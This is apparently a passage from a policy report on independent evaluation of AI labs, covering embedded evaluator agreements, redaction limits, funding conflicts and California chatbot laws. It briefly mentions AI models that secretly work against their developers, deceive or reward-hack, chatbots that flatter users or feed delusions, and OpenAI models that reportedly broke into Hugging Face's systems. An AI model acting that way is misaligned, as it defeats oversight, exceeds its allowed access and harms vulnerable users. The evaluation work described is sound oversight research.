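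Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, according to the two sources. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

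Reuters' sources are anonymous, but Anthropic confirmed part of their account in its reply. A new evaluator whose report needs the company's approval does not publish "without editorial control". Readers of a report from inside Anthropic therefore need to know which terms its authors worked under.

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its rules for handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026).

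Embedded evaluation depends heavily on what staff are willing to say. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell an evaluator in the same building things they would not put in a formal document, including worries they have not raised with their managers. Any company would object to staff sharing confidential material without permission, but employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may be more careful about what they say unless the company tells them in writing what they may discuss.

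### What the companies agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided equipment and workspace and can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

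A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators and presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises to the US government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms for Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's agreement in more detail. Under the terms OpenAI announced, it can ask evaluators to delay publication.

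| Evaluator | People and time | What they can reach | Who sets the questions | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | METR | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, researchers | Apollo tests four claims within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions and delay, and must confirm what its staff say |
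| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | METR sets priorities within that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their chains of thought, selected internal tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Transluce, but OpenAI decides on requests for more access | OpenAI can request redactions and delay; no results on internal-only models |
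| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of researchers | The models' internal workings | The work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire will publish lessons as the work proceeds; OpenAI can redact and request delay |

Charnock and colleagues use "employee-like" to mean access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors or senior safety researchers. OpenAI's agreements provide less than that, and Transluce says so about its own. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms do not fulfil Altman's promise.

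Unlike the others, Goodfire produces findings mainly for OpenAI's staff, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. On Stanford CRFM's scale, that would make Goodfire closer to a second party than a third party. OpenAI reportedly also considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

METR's independence from Anthropic is also open to question. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

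METR has since published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, which is some evidence that friendships don't decide its findings. Its lack of authority is a harder concern to dismiss, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its government supervisors. METR therefore can't rate as highly independent on Adan and colleagues' scale.

### Apollo's publication rules

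Apollo plans two reports on whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. The first covers training, and the second covers tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect such behaviour. The rules for these reports would matter just as much in a study of chatbot users.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule protects the conclusions better than the evidence for them. Suppose an evaluator working under the same rule found that ChatGPT's filter missed 40 per cent of suicidal messages in an internal test. OpenAI could argue that the design of the test was confidential, and perhaps the figure too. If both were redacted, the evaluator could still write that the filter often failed, but readers would not know whether "often"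 meant 10 per cent or 60.

A second rule bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, but it gives the company control over facts that only its staff know. Suppose an engineer told an evaluator that alerts to parents had failed for a week, and the logs from that week no longer existed. The evaluator could not report the failure unless the company confirmed it.

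The evaluator could, however, report that the company had refused an attestation and explain how this limited the conclusions. Apollo Research may do the same for redactions. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement. They help more when the explanation can be specific. A parent would learn something useful from "We could not confirm whether alerts worked in April", but not from "OpenAI declined one attestation".

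Transluce has similar rights. It will publish a list of the access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with influence over the company will see the evidence. But Transluce is allowed to publish results only about released models. If it found a serious fault in an unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public, even if OpenAI planned to use that model in ChatGPT.

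### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most substantial report by evaluators inside a company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the practical details. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a total of about 28 person-weeks, compared with three in the March trial. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

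The team interviewed about 15 employees. It also reviewed staff surveys and internal data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The work began before Amodei's promise, and only its last two weeks came after Anthropic announced employee-like access, so the report only partly tests the new arrangement.

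METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

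Access to Anthropic's private documents gave METR something no outside tester could have found. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and METR also read the private version. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low.

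METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A chatbot company would mislead people in the same way if it said its filter missed "fewer than 10 per cent" of crises when its own estimate was 9.9 per cent.

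METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set. Embedded evaluators can therefore correct a company's public account even when they can't publish everything the correction is based on.

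The public still has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts might interpret it differently, but they cannot see it. Interpretation matters a good deal, since Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

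Redaction has not always been so heavy. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risks of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Much of the difference is probably because the later assessment covered how fast Anthropic was progressing and why, which its competitors would like to know.

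### The case for company redaction, and against it

Evaluators who work in a company's office learn more than they asked about, because they overhear conversations and see other people's screens. Charnock and colleagues note that leaks could help competitors or people who want to misuse AI. If companies could not redact secrets from reports, they would probably show evaluators less. Government, nuclear and pharmaceutical audits also allow redaction.

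A company that voluntarily lets evaluators in also takes risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. Evaluators may find embarrassing faults, and a court may demand the evaluators' records. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, for example, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. Charnock and colleagues worry that such risks will discourage companies from taking part. They still think companies will have to accept most of them, because an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would provide no assurance.

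The main difficulty is that trade secrets and evidence of risk are often the same information. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. The company usually has the advantage because the evaluator hopes to return. The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned that badly designed assessment could protect companies more than people, and that warning applies here. A company can truthfully say that independent experts have worked in its offices for months, and few customers will ask what those experts had to leave out.

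Charnock and colleagues recommend a "narrowly defined" right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any cuts were material to the conclusions. METR's report on Anthropic does state this, but the right to redact was broad. It covered any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns.

There are other ways to address some of the companies' fears. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. Similar waiting periods, and a rule that evaluators use only company computers, would make it harder to carry secrets to a rival. A published report could still reveal a secret, so some redaction would still be necessary. Transluce can appeal disputed redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee,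 which is better than having no appeal, but a referee with no ties to OpenAI would be more convincing.

Charnock and colleagues also mention contracts that would let a company withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out. This could do more damage than redaction, because the public might never learn that an assessment had taken place. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments and find serious faults in four, and the companies withdraw from three of those four. The public would see seven reports, only one describing serious faults, and would put the rate at 14 per cent instead of 40. Announcing every assessment at the start, as Apollo and Transluce have done, makes a missing report easier to notice.

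### Does any embedded evaluator study harm to consumers?

The published plans for METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire do not cover self-harm, emotional dependence, age checks or protections for teenagers. OpenAI says its first assessments concern "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Alignment means, roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, but it mentions no study of harm to users in its announcement.

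Transluce's project comes closest. It will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. A manipulative model could hurt a lonely user, but Transluce will be assessing OpenAI's tests rather than studying what happens to ChatGPT's users. Its staff do have relevant experience from running the large study of simulated users in crisis and from their work on child safety.

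Charnock and colleagues start with companies' internal use of AI because the risks are urgent and nobody can assess them properly without access to internal systems. Both reasons are sensible, and the second also applies to many questions about consumers. An embedded evaluator could look up the error rates of the classifier behind OpenAI's 0.15 per cent figure for suicidal planning. The evaluator could also settle the dispute over ChatGPT's alerts by checking when each of Common Sense Media's test accounts finished linking, and whether the system generated an alert that never arrived.

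Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a company state a safety claim and evaluators try to verify or refute it. Apollo designed this method for models that secretly subvert their developers, but it would also suit consumer chatbots. For example, evaluators with inside access could check the claim that "ChatGPT alerts parents when a teenager may be in danger."

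Companies would have much less reason to redact such a study. Knowing how many suicidal messages ChatGPT's classifier misses would hardly help a competitor build a better model, so Anthropic's reason for cutting METR's evidence would rarely apply. OpenAI could fairly withhold users' conversations and the exact wording that gets past the classifier. An evaluator could still report, for example, that the classifier missed 30 of 200 test messages, and parents could understand that figure without seeing the messages.

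OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. It is again meant to cover OpenAI's alignment tests.

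## Who pays for independent evaluation?

Evaluators need money for staff, computing power and accounts. Brundage and colleagues report that most of it comes from philanthropists and AI companies. Governments also provide some. Companies also give evaluators free use of their models, which can be worth as much as a grant.

### Where the money comes from

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it has accepted access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and companies charge by the token. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits OpenAI paid for, to investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. An evaluator that refuses fees may therefore be unable to finish its work if a company withdraws its credits. METR also relies on donations,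 including about $17 million in 2024 from the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists.

OpenAI offers its outside testers cash, free use of its models or both, and says that no payment depends on the results. But according to the contract excerpts it has published, the agreement's terms are confidential, so a tester who signs it can't freely tell readers how much OpenAI paid.

Evaluators funded by grants are not paid directly by the company they assess. AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote audits of AI companies, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 toward a target of $13 million, which would pay 14 staff for two years. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, a summary of a Fortune report, lists the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's donors. That company works on insurance for AI, so it would probably benefit if audits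 became common.

Donors may also have money in the companies that evaluators assess. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the links between AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. His later article adds that the forum's AEF-1 standard allows donors not to disclose such stakes. These links don't prove that anyone softened a finding, and Bak-Coleman says he is criticising the structure rather than individuals. He asks whether the public would trust safety inspectors with similar ties to oil or tobacco companies.

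Public money removes the chatbot company's influence over evaluators' salaries, but politicians can change what an institute studies. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Consumer groups take company money too. Common Sense Media has worked with OpenAI since January 2024, when they agreed to produce AI guidelines and educational material for families. In January 2026 they jointly backed a proposed ballot measure in California on children's safety with AI. That August, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", so OpenAI's support did not lead to a good rating. It could still influence choices that readers can't see, such as which product the group tests first.

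| Evaluator | Source of support | Published amount | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Hugging Face investigation | Credits from OpenAI | $400,000 | OpenAI |
| AVERI | Donations | $7.5 million raised of a $13 million target | Donors |
| UK AISI | The British government | £66 million a year | Ministers |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture | At least $1 billion each over five years, for building capacity | Either company |

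### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to evaluate its models under a partnership announced on 18 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes searching for weaknesses in models and testing their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but is paying because neither exists yet.

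Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Stanciuc describes Accenture as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The AI Evaluator Forum's rule against other significant business, published on the day of the September announcement, would disqualify Accenture because of these ties.

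The usual warning about such ties is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) blame Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, for ignoring signs of fraud to protect its consulting fees. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work.

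Accenture is less dependent on Anthropic's fees than a small evaluator would be. Its yearly revenue is about $70 billion, so even if it received all of Anthropic's $200 million a year, that would be only 0.3 per cent. Their joint business is a bigger concern, because Accenture could lose customers for its own Claude services if it reported that Claude was unsafe. Paying Accenture's evaluators from a pooled fund would not remove that conflict, so the fund would have to hire someone else.

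### How payment can affect an honest evaluator

A company can influence results just by choosing its evaluator. Deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful takes judgement, and even trained graders often disagree. Suppose three honest evaluators read the same 1,000 replies, and the strictest calls 70 harmful, the next 50 and the most lenient 30. A company that knows how strict each one is can hire the most lenient and truthfully report that an outside expert found a failure rate of 3 per cent.

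The hope of repeat work can influence an evaluator more than the current fee does. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million for each assessment and hopes to do four more next year. If a harsh report would cut the chance of getting that work from 90 to 60 per cent, it would cost the evaluator $1.2 million in expected income, more than the fee for the report. Even without meaning to, the evaluator may accept the company's explanation of a doubtful result too readily.

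Whoever pays for an evaluation can also limit its scope. If a chatbot's filter works less well late in long conversations, the company could pay for a test of single questions only, and the evaluator would truthfully report a low failure rate.

Refusing payment does not solve all of these problems, because METR and other unpaid evaluators still need the company's cooperation to see future models. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter therefore calls for protection against retaliation as well as funding that continues after an unflattering report.

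### Credit ratings and pollution audits

Other industries show what can happen when companies pay for their own assessments. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to judge the risk of their securities, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Kalkar and colleagues explain that a bank that was refused a top AAA rating by one agency could try another. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, had given AAA ratings to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year.

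The downgrades don't prove that the fees were to blame, because the agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses a better comparison. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Between those dates, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's also charged the companies, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

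An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence, because chance decided which system each factory used. Many factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution for the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories over two years. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

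- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that agreed with the second team's.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

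The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Chatbot behavior is also harder to check than chimney emissions. A second team can easily confirm whether an alert reached a parent's phone, but if two teams disagree about whether a reply was harmful, the first may have been lenient or the two may have different standards.

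### Late disclosure at FrontierMath

Funding can also create a conflict of interest before anyone runs a test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, but Epoch did not disclose this at the time. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised paper around the same time.

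Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that OpenAI was involved. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Besiroglu said it had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

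No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke that promise. The public version of o3 scored only about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test. Readers could not have weighed any of this in November because they did not know that OpenAI had paid for the test Epoch would run on OpenAI's models.

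Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the start who was funding the work and who would have access to it. It now discloses OpenAI's role alongside the benchmark. It also arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. When it added 50 harder problems in 2025, it kept 20 of those to itself. If a model had trained on the solutions OpenAI held, it should do worse on the problems whose solutions Epoch withheld. Fifty problems are enough to reveal a drop in score from 25 to 10 per cent, but a drop from 25 to 20 could easily be chance.

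The same precaution would make sense when a chatbot company pays for a test of how its chatbot replies to suicidal users. The evaluator could keep some of the test conversations secret from the company and publish the results for those separately from the rest.

### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies should pay for evaluation but have no say in who does it. A law would require them to pay fees into a common fund in advance. A government-approved body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees and choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the fund. A public body would approve its budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year.

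For example, the fund might pay for a test of a company's claim that its chatbot alerts parents when a teenager is in danger. The work would go through these steps:

1. Qualified evaluators submit plans for the test. A committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest first checks their methods, expertise and security, and compares prices only among plans that pass.
2. If several evaluators qualify, the committee uses rotation or open competition to choose one. The company can object to a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but can't ask for someone else because it expects a kinder report.
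3. The administrator pays in stages, such as when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over the evidence and submits the final report. Payment depends on whether competent staff followed the approved plan. The evaluator earns no more for a favourable result, or for finding more failures.
4. If the company says it has repaired the alerts, a protected reserve can pay for another test. Written rules determine when the administrator releases this money, and neither the company nor the original evaluator can veto the new test.

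The reserve would be especially useful for chatbots because companies update them often. With a reserve, someone could rerun the invented university team's 300 conversations after the company said it had fixed the filter.

The proposal resembles the Gujarat experiment in its central payment, neutral assignment and repeat tests. It lacks the experiment's bonus for accuracy, but reviews of evaluators' past work would affect their chances of getting new assignments, which could also encourage accuracy.

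Koivula and Tlaie had suggested a voluntary version in July 2025, in which the Frontier Model Forum would help set up a fund run by an independent non-profit. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which came to between $10 million and $50 million for the largest companies. Five companies of that size would provide $50 million to $250 million a year. Even the lower figure is several times AVERI's target of $6.5 million a year. But the Forum is an industry association that represents the companies that would be assessed, and any company could stop contributing after a bad report.

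### The clearinghouse and its precedents

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to audits. As in Kalkar and colleagues' plan, companies would not choose their own auditor. The main difference is that companies could decide whether to join and pay the fee. Voluntary membership might meet less resistance from the industry, but a company that expected a bad result could stay out. If only the five safest of ten chatbots joined, the clearinghouse's reports would make the industry look safer than it was.

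Both proposals draw on the way the United States oversees company accounts. After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors, funded by compulsory fees from listed companies and stockbrokers. The fees pay for the regulator, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for collecting compulsory fees, but not for assigning evaluators to companies.

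| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses or removes the assessor | Main weakness as a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | AI companies, by law | The fund's administrator | Needs new laws and institutions |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Companies can stay out |
| PCAOB | Listed companies and stockbrokers, by law | Each company hires its own auditor | Auditors still depend on their clients |
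| "Skilled person" reviews by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | The firm may choose its own reviewer |
| Trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts | Meta: initially $130 million over six years, with later additions | Trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early | Meta can stop adding money |

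Britain's skilled-person reviews could be a quick way to investigate a particular problem. If parental alerts failed, for example, a regulator could choose an expert and bill the company, without waiting for a fund to be set up. Meta's trust protects individual board members well, because Meta does not hold their contracts and can't take back money it has paid in. A chatbot company could set up a similar trust without new legislation, but it would eventually need more money from the company.

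Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This would work for harms that lead to claims, such as a lawsuit by a bereaved family. An insurer has less reason to pay for research into whether a chatbot makes users lonelier, because few users are likely to sue over loneliness.

### Cost, capture and the shortage of evaluators

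Compulsory evaluation could be too expensive for small companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might abandon their products. Kalkar and colleagues would charge fees on a sliding scale and require evaluation only where the risk justified it. A start-up that spent $20 million would pay $10,000 at Koivula and Tlaie's rate. That would hardly cover a serious test, so larger companies would have to subsidise the start-up's evaluation. This subsidy seems reasonable for consumer chatbots, because a small company can run a companion app that thousands of lonely teenagers use.

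AI companies might also gain influence over the fund itself, by lobbying for low fees or friendly administrators. Separate governance and conflict-of-interest rules would make this harder. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle manufacturers, is an encouraging precedent. It keeps its sponsors away from the committees that choose and review research. In 2000 it published a reanalysis confirming a link between air pollution and early death that industry groups had disputed. But a pooled fund alone would not address Bak-Coleman's complaint about staff who move between AI companies, charities and evaluators, so the administrator would also need to exclude people with recent ties to the company under assessment.

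Politicians could interfere too. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but that provision did not become law. The Federation of American Scientists says that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is one reason it wants private auditors to do the testing. A federal clearinghouse could face the same pressure when assigning those auditors. Advance payments and a reserve would help a fund finish its current work during a political dispute, but they wouldn't protect it from a government determined to close it.

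The shortage of evaluators may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside assessments of the most advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Assigning evaluators neutrally achieves little if only two organisations can do the job and both have worked closely with the company. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) had already reported concerns about too few evaluators, too little funding and auditors coming under their clients' influence. The agency favoured more federal support.

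Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the fund for training, shared methods and new evaluators. Training enough specialists in the internal workings of AI models would take years, but many tests of consumer chatbots need other skills. Clinicians can judge replies to people in crisis, and survey researchers can follow users over several months. Consumer groups already know how to set up test accounts and check whether parents receive alerts. A fund could start by paying them to repeat those tests after each major update.

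## What does the law require companies to open to outsiders?

Most of the access described so far depends on the company's consent. American states have begun to require more, mainly for chatbots that children use. By 2029, a new California law will require large chatbot companies to have an outside auditor check how they protect children. But the auditor will report to the company, and the public will see only a summary that the company writes.

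### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 American states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the maker of Character.AI. The group was bipartisan (Friedman 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General has posted online, they object to chatbots that flatter users to win their approval or that encourage their delusions. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* lists some of the deaths cited in the letter, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California.

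Several of the requests concerned outsiders. The attorneys general wanted companies to:

- accept independent audits that state and federal regulators could review;
- let academics and civil-society groups test systems before release, without retaliation, and publish the results without the company's approval;
- carry out regular assessments of their products' effects on children;
- commit publicly to releasing the results of safety tests.

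The letter created no new duties, but a company that ignored it risked a lawsuit under existing laws over the conduct the letter described. *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists these laws, which cover defective products, deceptive practices, children's privacy and unlicensed mental-health advice.

In their letter, the attorneys general asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. According to The Star's *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general* (2025), Microsoft and Google declined to comment, and Meta and Apple did not immediately respond. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in embedded evaluators, but those evaluators do not study the harms in the letter, and both companies can redact what the evaluators write.

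### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

California's attorney general did not sign the letter, but the state already had a law on the subject, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and to have a published protocol for conversations about suicide. For users the company knows to be minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit content.

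From July 2027, SB 243 also makes companies report each year how often their chatbots referred someone to a crisis service. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the figures. They will be useful, but they count only the referrals a chatbot made. If a company reports 700,000 referrals, readers won't know whether 750,000 conversations called for a referral or two million.

In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis for the California Legislature, he said he wanted to protect children without a law that would "effectively ban" their use of the technology. He promised to work on a new bill in 2026. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed a joint ballot measure, which would have put the question to voters. In April 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the subject's return to the Legislature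 but opposed the resulting bill unless legislators amended it (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026).

The bill's audit rules became weaker before it was signed. In March, the bill required an annual audit and reporting by the Attorney General, according to an analysis for the California Senate. A later analysis for the California Legislature describes a version in which the Attorney General would also have written standards for auditors and set up a process for qualified researchers. The law Newsom signed on 10 September requires an audit every two years and contains neither the standards nor the process.

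### Which chatbots Adam's Law covers

SB 1119 is named "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a Californian who died at 16 following long conversations with ChatGPT. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what a product can do, not how the company markets it. A chatbot counts if it gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT seems likely to qualify, since it remembers earlier conversations and many people talk to it about their troubles. The definition excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

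Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that identifies children and keeps them out avoids most of the other duties, including the audit.

The age checks may make outside testing harder. In the chatbot's app, a tester can still pose as a 13-year-old by setting up a phone for an invented child, because phones and app stores will pass the user's age bracket to the app. In a web browser, the user may have to show an identity document or let software estimate their age from their face. An adult researcher posing as a child would fail either check, and under California's proposed rules, typing in a false birth date would not be enough.

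### The risk assessment

From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The law lists four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The company must summarise the results of "any evaluation" for each harm, describe its methods and record what it did to reduce the risks. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests.

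The law sets no minimum number of tests and no failure rate that would block a release, and it does not require the company to publish the assessment. Parents get a "child safety policy", a high-level description of the safeguards.

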